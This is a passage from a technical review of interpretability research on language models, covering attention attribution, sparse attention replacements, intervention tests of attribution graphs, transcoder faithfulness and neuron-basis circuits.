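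A score of 5.4 doesn't determine the attention weight, because softmax compares it with the scores of all other positions. If "visiting" scores 3.4, "Sue" gets about 7.4 times as much attention. If another pair of features raised the score for "visiting" by 2, the two would get equal attention, though the table would not change. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. Some information about position can also be missing, because many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key calculation according to each token's position, so this information need not be in the residual stream.

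*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats the features of a whole dictionary as if they competed for attention, and describes an asymmetry between query and key features. A query feature distributes a fixed amount of attention, so it becomes specialized if one key feature scores well above the rest. A key feature collects attention from many separate queries, so it dominates only if it outscores other key features for many of them.

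The number of feature pairs grows quadratically, so with 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions, so each head has 2.1 million terms. Sorting them by size works for a single prompt, but describing a head across all prompts requires considering the whole dictionary. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, which gives about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, one of its methods takes the 100 key features with the highest value scores, then the 100 query features that attend most strongly to each of them. This leaves 10,000 pairs, but the method would miss pairs that matter because they keep the head from attending to a token.

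Other methods don't need a list of pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the query vector into a few low-dimensional parts, such as one for order and one for word identity. The contributions of these parts and a remainder add up to the full score, so the remainder is what the named features leave unexplained. If two parts overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever one the researcher removes first. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also search for low-dimensional signals in tokens that cause heads to attend to those tokens.

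This helps little if the behavior is spread over several heads, because the largest pairs in one head may explain only part of it, and some of those pairs may belong to an unrelated behavior of the same head. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons.

### Which heads carry an edge

To use QK attributions in a graph, a researcher has to know which heads to examine. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and there are too many routes through the heads between them to check one by one.

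Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so that each path goes through at most one head. The part of an edge that goes through head $h$ is its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_s W_{OV}^{h}\, v_t^{\top}\big)\,\alpha^{h}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activities of the source and target, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $\alpha^h$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. An ordinary attribution graph shows only the total over all heads.

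The drawback is that the graph no longer has transcoders, so its edges through MLPs rely on gradients again and may hold only for the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues also tried adding SAEs for the attention outputs to a transcoder graph, which would have avoided this problem. They also tried multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic researchers describe in their Transformer Circuits Thread. Each feature of a multitoken transcoder moves information between tokens using its own learned mix of the original heads' attention patterns. With both alternatives, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

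### What QK attributions add on the failed prompts

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found both steps of induction in Haiku. At the first "Sally", several heads carry information from "Aunt" and activate features for "the last token was Aunt". These heads' attention scores come mainly from first-name features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The mechanism is therefore more specialized than the one in two-layer models, at least on this prompt.

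To test the second step, they took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only the QK calculation. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Since the OV circuits still received the original vector, the change must have come from where the heads read. They probably had to alter so many heads because of self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

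For the multiple-choice question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. This is partly due to the constant term on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported it. The "correct answer" features themselves seem to combine "end of World War 2" features in the question with features for 1945, but error nodes hide how this information moves between the tokens.

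They also studied a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), and Haiku answers "grand". The original graph has edges from "small" features to "large" features but doesn't show what reverses the meaning. A limited group of heads carries these edges. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku predict "petit" or words with a similar meaning, such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

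### Heads that check whether a statement is correct

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku outputs "Yes". If "yellow" is replaced with "red", it outputs "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of a banana and compares it with the color in the question, as they had expected. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received much of their input from rather general features at "banana", and these inputs didn't explain why the answers differed.

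The difference is in which attention heads carry the information, with one group, the concordance heads, carrying it for yellow and another, the discordance heads, carrying it for red. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" have the opposite effect. The heads' OV circuits then turn the information read at "banana" into features for a plausible property or a discordant statement. An ordinary attribution graph doesn't show how the color is compared with "banana", because it treats the attention scores as constants.

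Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted attention between the two groups and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the statement and all must agree.

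The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the feature for the second number. The model doesn't seem to calculate the sum and then compare it with 23. This suggests that checking an answer can use a different mechanism from producing one, although Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary.

Their results are case studies, so they don't show how often QK attributions would explain an arbitrary prompt. The heads are also named for what they do on these prompts, and they may do other things elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining this second issue by showing how a head behaves across the full range of texts.

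### Replacing attention with sparse heads

Transcoders replace an MLP with many sparse units, and researchers have tried the same with attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a replacement called Lorsa to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction from earlier positions and writes a single direction, so one number describes its activity:

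$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A head's activity at position $i$ is the sum of $A_{ij} v_j$ over positions $j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value the head reads at position $j$. If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens with values of 4 and 1, its activity is 3.1, and 2.8 of that comes from the first token. Only the most active heads at each position contribute to the output.

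| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to behavior spread over several original heads. One such head performs induction only for the word "you", and two original heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to it. For "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and a third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

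He et al. also had a language model score how easy Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia were to interpret. Lorsa heads scored significantly higher in six of 24 comparisons and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the rest. Most of the Lorsa heads they trained were inactive, though, as were most features of the SAEs they trained on attention outputs. Lorsa's errors correlated with the errors of those SAEs, so the two methods may miss some of the same information.

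Lorsa is better at separating what heads copy than why they read from a position. The replacement became much less accurate when He and colleagues gave it smaller QK circuits, so they kept the circuits at their original size and let 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each one. They also looked for Lorsa heads that influence the queries or keys of later heads, as in induction, but their early attempts failed. The conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports clear circuits in a toy transformer whose computation they made fully sparse.

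OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in "complete replacement models". *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April 2026 that users can make graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Lorsa heads appear as nodes next to the transcoder features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa node also lists the features that contribute most to its attention, separately and in pairs. In the "Mary Sue" table, the separate contributions are the row and column totals, and the pairs are the cells. Anyone with a browser can now use QK attribution, but neither page measures how much of the model's attention these features explain.

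### Training a model to use fewer connections

Researchers can also change the model itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a gate on every attention connection. A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates as long as the prediction loss stays below a target:

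$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

$|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the prediction loss and $\tau$ is the target. With targets slightly above the original losses (3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2, 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo), only 0.22% of connections stayed active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. GPT-2 then averages far fewer than one connection per head per token, so most heads read nothing at most positions.

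This makes it much easier to find the heads behind an edge. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. On average, 90% of an edge's attribution came from 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model, and from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. Calculating these contributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours. In a separate patching test on continuing a repeated sequence of letters, nine heads in the sparse model explained 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original.

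They then examined why the heads attended to those tokens. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small", whereas the original GPT-2 needed more than 40 heads. Features for bracketed tokens influenced the queries most, while "opposite" and "large" features had the most influence on the keys. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had changed the answer by suppressing "opposite" features on the query side, so the two models may use queries and keys differently.

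The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model. Draye and colleagues kept its predictions close to the original's, and the sparse OLMo largely kept its benchmark scores, but training can change how a model computes its answers without changing the answers. This may not matter to someone who can choose which model to deploy, but for someone who wants to know why the original GPT-2 attended to "large", the sparse model only provides a hypothesis to test. The graphs in CLT-Forge still freeze attention, so they don't show how it chooses which tokens to read. Draye and colleagues plan to add this using sparse post-training.

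## Testing a graph against the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, even when it comes from an unmodified model, because its nodes and edges describe the local replacement model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the replacement model's output matches the original's on the prompt only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that had learned nothing would match just as well, because the error nodes would contain every MLP's entire output.

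Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could reproduce every activation on its training text and still have learned a different function from the original model's, which would show only on unfamiliar input. They hoped to limit this risk by training on a broad range of text and by making the CLT match the MLP output at every layer instead of only the final prediction.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can return the same list after different steps. Two algorithms that had to agree after every step would probably be the same algorithm, and matching each layer puts a similar constraint on transcoders. But he constructed a small case in which this was not enough. His "original model" calculates absolute values with two neurons per input:

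$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it found the same two units. He then made 5% of the training examples identical, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this point and produced all three outputs. The original model has no special mechanism for the point, but the sparsity penalty favors this solution because one active feature replaces three. He calls the note very preliminary, and the model is tiny, but the result shows that accurate and readable features can compute outputs differently from the original model.

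Researchers therefore change a feature inside the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### Constrained patching

A CLT feature is awkward to patch because it writes to many layers. Adding the change at every layer during an ordinary run can count the same effect twice. For example, a feature in layer 1 might write 1.0 to layer 2's output and 0.5 to layer 3's, when the model's layer 3 produces that 0.5 only in response to layer 2. Injecting both amounts then gives 1.0 at layer 3, half from the injection and half from the MLP's own response.

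Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which settles the MLP outputs in advance:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a feature, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activity, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, they calculate what the MLP output would be with the feature's new activity.
4. They hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let all later MLPs run normally. The attention patterns stay as recorded.
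5. They measure the later features and the output probabilities.

The new MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the feature's original activity and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature. If its activity is 2, setting $M$ to −1 adds −4 times the decoder vector. To patch a supernode, they do this for all of its members together.

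Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting, but it also stops MLPs in the range from reacting to the patch. A short range leaves out much of what the feature writes, but extending it too far overwrites the reactions the researcher wants to observe. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features work mostly through features in layer 13 and later, such as "say _A". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13, then to shrink.

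They also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range after each change. This includes how features inside the range react, but only as the CLT predicts, and repeated encoding and decoding can cause cascading errors. They prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because each patch changes less.

### Direct edges pass almost automatically

In a graph where feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token, the edge from A to B measures how far A's decoder vectors point along B's encoder vector. Patching A changes exactly those decoder vectors. If the edge is 2.0 and the range ends where B reads the stream, removing A lowers B's input by 2.0. This would happen even if the original model did not use B, since B's activity is just a value the CLT calculates from the stream. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the effect on B comes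 "for free". The informative test is whether C and the token's logit also fall, because those effects have to pass through the original model's MLPs.

In their case studies, the effects of suppressing features mostly matched the graphs. In the "DAG" example, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" group made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other group. This fits a graph in which the two groups contribute through parallel paths.

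Arithmetic gave a more mixed result. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not what would replace it.

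These tests are also lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually patch whole supernodes, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and pick the range of layers where patching has the largest effect. A graph makes much finer predictions, down to the effect of any one feature at any layer on any other feature.

A large enough intervention might change the answer whichever features a researcher picks, so a control is important. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses random features from outside all the labeled groups as its control, matching the number in each layer to the group under test. If only the labeled group changes the answer as intended, neither the size of the intervention nor its depth in the model explains the result.

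### Why suppression goes below zero

Setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically multiplied activities by −1, and sometimes needed a larger negative multiplier. Multiplying "say _A" by −1 had only a minor effect on "DAG", while multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. They attribute this partly to "say _A" containing only one feature, compared with six in "say D_". "Say _A" also affects the output only through "say DA_".

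More generally, they suspect that their patches capture each mechanism incompletely. Several features usually share a role, and a constrained patch leaves out whatever a feature writes after the end of the range. Suppose the model's signal for the letter A has a strength of 10, and the patched feature supplies 4 of it. With the feature multiplied by $M$, the signal is $6 + 4M$:

| Factor $M$ | Remaining signal |
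|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 10 |
| 0 | 6 |
| −1 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 0 |

On this explanation, the negative factor compensates for the parts of the signal that the patch doesn't reach. But a CLT feature's activity is never negative in normal use, so a strong patch can push the model into states it wouldn't otherwise enter. If the answer changes only at −5, the feature's direction can affect the answer, but its normal activity may contribute very little. The same caution applies when researchers add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, because this often requires an activity well above the feature's usual level.

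### How accurately graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically by removing each feature in turn on a sample of 20 prompts. They used the KL divergence to measure how much each removal changed the model's predictions, and compared this with three numbers known beforehand. The best predictor was the feature's total influence on the output, which includes indirect paths, followed by the strength of its direct edge to the output and then its activity. This supports pruning graphs by influence, since a feature can be very active without having much effect.

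They then examined pairs of features. For each feature, they removed what it wrote in three consecutive layers, starting with its own, and recorded how much the activity of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. Few pairs had a high influence score but no measurable effect, or the reverse.

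The correlation probably overstates how well graphs predict the original model's behavior, because some of these pairs have direct edges, and the way those edges are defined nearly guarantees that patching will confirm them. Both quantities also ignore signs, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the graph correctly distinguishes activation from inhibition.

A third test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same small change to the residual stream at one token in both models and measured how the later layers shifted. One layer on, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is scaled so that a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no shift scores 1, the lowest error possible at that cosine similarity is 0.36, so the replacement model's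 shifts must have been about the right length.

The errors compounded over further layers. The direction of the shifts drifted gradually, but their size could end up far off, and larger CLTs did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. If a change doubles the length of the stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, while the local replacement model still divides by the old one. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well as CLTs. Their error was lower after one layer, but it grew slightly faster after that for the largest ones.

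A claim about what a feature does a layer or two later therefore has much better support than a claim about a chain through ten layers. The successful case studies are consistent with this, because they only needed the effect to go in the right direction and used strong patches on whole groups of features. Errors also build up in image models when transcoders run without correction. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier's accuracy stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late MLPs, but fell with both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders when they replaced the MLPs at all layers and positions.

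### Error nodes and inactive features

An intervention can only test what the graph shows. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Haiku for malware in text with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before the answer, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't use the graph to trace what led to the refusal. The CLT probably reconstructs such text badly because its training data contained little like it.

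Ameisen and colleagues reply that they found interesting mechanisms in their case studies despite the error nodes. Interventions can confirm a path regardless of what else the graph contains, but they do not show that it is the main one. The researchers describe their circuits as partial.

Inactive features are harder to notice because they leave no gap in the graph. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and gets 3 from the wording of a question and −4 from a familiar name. Its total input is −1, so it is inactive. Without the name, its input would be 3, above the threshold, and the model might decline to answer. The model answers because this feature is suppressed, but the graph shows neither the feature nor the edge that suppressed it.

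To find these features, Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in at least one of the two. A researcher can add such features to a graph by hand, but must first guess which comparison to make, whereas the main attraction of attribution graphs is that they don't require a hypothesis in advance. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead remove active features one at a time and note which inactive ones switch on.

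### When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" through the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features, their CLT is unfaithful on this prompt, because its graph leaves that chain out.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that the training loss encourages CLTs to skip real steps. A longer account on the forum LessWrong gives the details. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand that takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and tests whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

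$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The answer $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ. The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table that wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. A graph of this CLT would lead straight from the inputs to the answer, although the real network fails when the connection between its layers is cut. Per-layer transcoders learned the correct second step.

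A constrained patch covering both layers would not expose this mistake, because it would write the feature's change directly into the second layer's output and the answer would change as the graph predicts. The paper recommends blocking only what the second layer receives from the first. The behavior should then persist if the two layers merely strengthen the same feature, and fail if they perform a real two-step computation.

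Training pushes the CLT toward the shortcut because an active feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty. The usual penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes to nine layers with a vector of length 1 for each, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty makes the difference larger.

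The evidence from real language models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth. Some of this shift toward early layers would occur even in a faithful CLT, because repeated features are merged into their first occurrence.

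The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for any form of "sell" combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs, so general knowledge of grammar contributes to the answer. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features, so the model appears to rely only on memorization.

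The verb features seem to be real in some sense. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up. Still, the researchers concede that the CLT could be right about the real license and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The many copies of the real license in circulation may also be relevant, since a repeated example led Olah's transcoder to memorize.

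Readers of the LessWrong account questioned whether skipping a step is a problem if the CLT always gives the right output. One reader cared about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers liked the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and a description of the first would be wrong about the second. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it does matter for finding out whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it.

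### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers incurs about the same penalty as nine features. The toy-network study described this as the most promising option but did not test it. A reader who tried it when training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it barely changed how active features were distributed over the layers and made the penalty harder to tune.

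Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of source and target pairs from about 3,200 to a few hundred, so training would also take less compute. A feature could still skip a step within its five layers, so the limit would mainly prevent long jumps.

Olah proposes training transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input, as well as its output. In his absolute value model, raising the first input changes only the first output. The feature that memorized the repeated point raises all three outputs together, so its Jacobian is clearly wrong even though its output on that point is right. Comparing full Jacobians would be very expensive, so he compares their effects on random vectors $v$:

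$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \big\rVert_2^2$$

Adding this term to the loss removed the memorizing feature, although it slightly distorted some of the others. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models. If a model stores a feature across ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain small effects from those other features, and a transcoder should not learn them. He tested the idea only on this single-layer toy problem.

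### Replicating a known mechanism

Researchers can also check a graph against a mechanism they already understand. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which examines how GPT-2 small compares years. Earlier work had traced this comparison to MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely tokens, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible end year, for every possible starting year.

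The graph correctly led from the "11" in "1711" to the prediction, and many of the features favored large numbers. In detail, however, they looked different from the known neurons:

| Feature | Active for starting years | Effect on the end year |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest input to "18" | Nearly all | Promotes large numbers, especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 06 to 14 | Promotes about 10 to 30, suppresses larger numbers |
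| Single year | 11 only | Promotes numbers around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Promotes small numbers, suppresses large ones |
| Opposites | Odd years | Promotes even numbers |

The first feature would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90, and the fourth seems to work against the task. The last feature is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. The known neurons depend more regularly on the starting year, whereas some CLT features look like entries in a lookup table.

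Goodfire thinks the result validates CLTs because they yielded relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. That seems fair for locating the mechanism, but less so for describing it. The researchers chose all the features from a single prompt, which may have favored narrow ones. Their calculation also treats each feature in isolation, and they did not remove any features to measure the effect. Lindsey and colleagues think the features are probably narrow because of how sparsity shapes transcoders. They raise a similar doubt about rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a feature for the rhyme itself. This could be how the model works, or the transcoder may have split up a simpler mechanism.

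### Features from models that have learned nothing

Readable features are even weaker evidence than they seem. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those on which the feature was active.

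In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

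A possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for, say, the word "river", and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues also found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. The study covers SAEs rather than transcoders, but researchers judge the labels on attribution graphs by much the same evidence. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomized models.

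Agreement between outputs can also mislead. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit of a certain kind in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and checked whether poor transcoders might be the reason. The replacement model predicted the same token as the original on 98.7% of the task's prompts, and the paper concludes that the transcoders cannot explain the missing circuit. But the CLT for the four-input network matched the original's outputs perfectly and still had no second step, so high agreement doesn't rule out the transcoders as the reason.

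Low reconstruction error is not a reliable sign that a replacement preserves the model's predictions either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and trained a linear map to correct the result. The corrected neurons reproduced the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Adding further terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems not to affect what the model does.

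## Circuits made of neurons instead of learned features

A graph whose nodes are the model's own neurons needs no transcoders and has no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce every MLP output exactly. The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with thresholded neurons, a baseline that keeps only neurons whose activation exceeds a set value. The transcoder features were easier to interpret and did better on measures of graph quality.

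Arora, Wu and colleagues object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that this leaves out the simplest comparison, which is to keep the gradient-based tracing method and replace the CLT's features with neurons. Their own experiments compare neurons with SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for a singular or plural verb, and SAE circuits needed about as many nodes. The result depended on which numbers they counted as neurons and how they calculated gradients.

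### Neurons and output coordinates

Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons with learned features treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as its neurons. They instead use the inputs to the MLP's last matrix, which is what "neuron" normally means.

The nonlinear function acts on each of these numbers separately, so the individual axes matter. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 90 degrees to (1, 1), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The MLP's output is added to the residual stream without passing through such a function, so training is less likely to give each of its entries a meaning.

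Arora and colleagues tested both choices on the same kind of subject-verb agreement that Marks and colleagues had studied. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They selected each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. Their main score, faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference that remains when they replace everything outside the circuit with averages. Marks and colleagues used the same score. For a second score, completeness, they replace the circuit with averages instead and leave everything else intact. Unlike the completeness of an attribution graph, this score should be as close to zero as possible.

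With integrated gradients, circuits made of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. This difference may explain part of the large gap that Marks and colleagues found between features and neurons. The attribution scores of true neurons varied more and had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of true neurons.

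### RelP and the choice of gradient rule

Integrated gradients required ten backward passes in these experiments and gives only an estimate. RelP, which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025, requires only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at the same time, adopted the name RelP, and applied it to individual neurons and the edges between them.

RelP runs the model normally but calculates gradients as if certain quantities were constants:

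| Operation | Calculation | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divides the vector by a measure of its size | The divisor |
| Attention | Adds up values, weighted by attention | The attention weights |
| SiLU, Llama's activation function | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(x)$ |

Attribution graphs treat the first two the same way. The third matters for neurons. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, which rises from 0 to 1. The SiLU curve is flat at about $x = -1.28$, where its output is −0.28. The ordinary gradient is zero there, so it attributes none of the output to the input. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.22 and multiplies it by the input, which gives −0.28, the whole output.

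A further correction is necessary because Llama's MLPs are gated. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the MLP calculates from the residual stream, after one of them has gone through SiLU:

$$h = g\,\sigma(g)\,u$$

With $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, $\sigma(g)$ is about 0.88 and $h$ is 5.28. Multiplying each number by its gradient assigns 5.28 to $g$ and 5.28 to $u$, so the total is twice the activation. Over a path through ten MLPs, this doubling would multiply the score by 1,024. RelP halves the gradient at each product, so the scores at every layer add up to the same total.

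A neuron's score is its gradient under these rules multiplied by its activation, or by the difference in activation between the two sentences of a pair. With this score, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons at each token. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream, so it closed the gap mainly by improving the neuron circuits.

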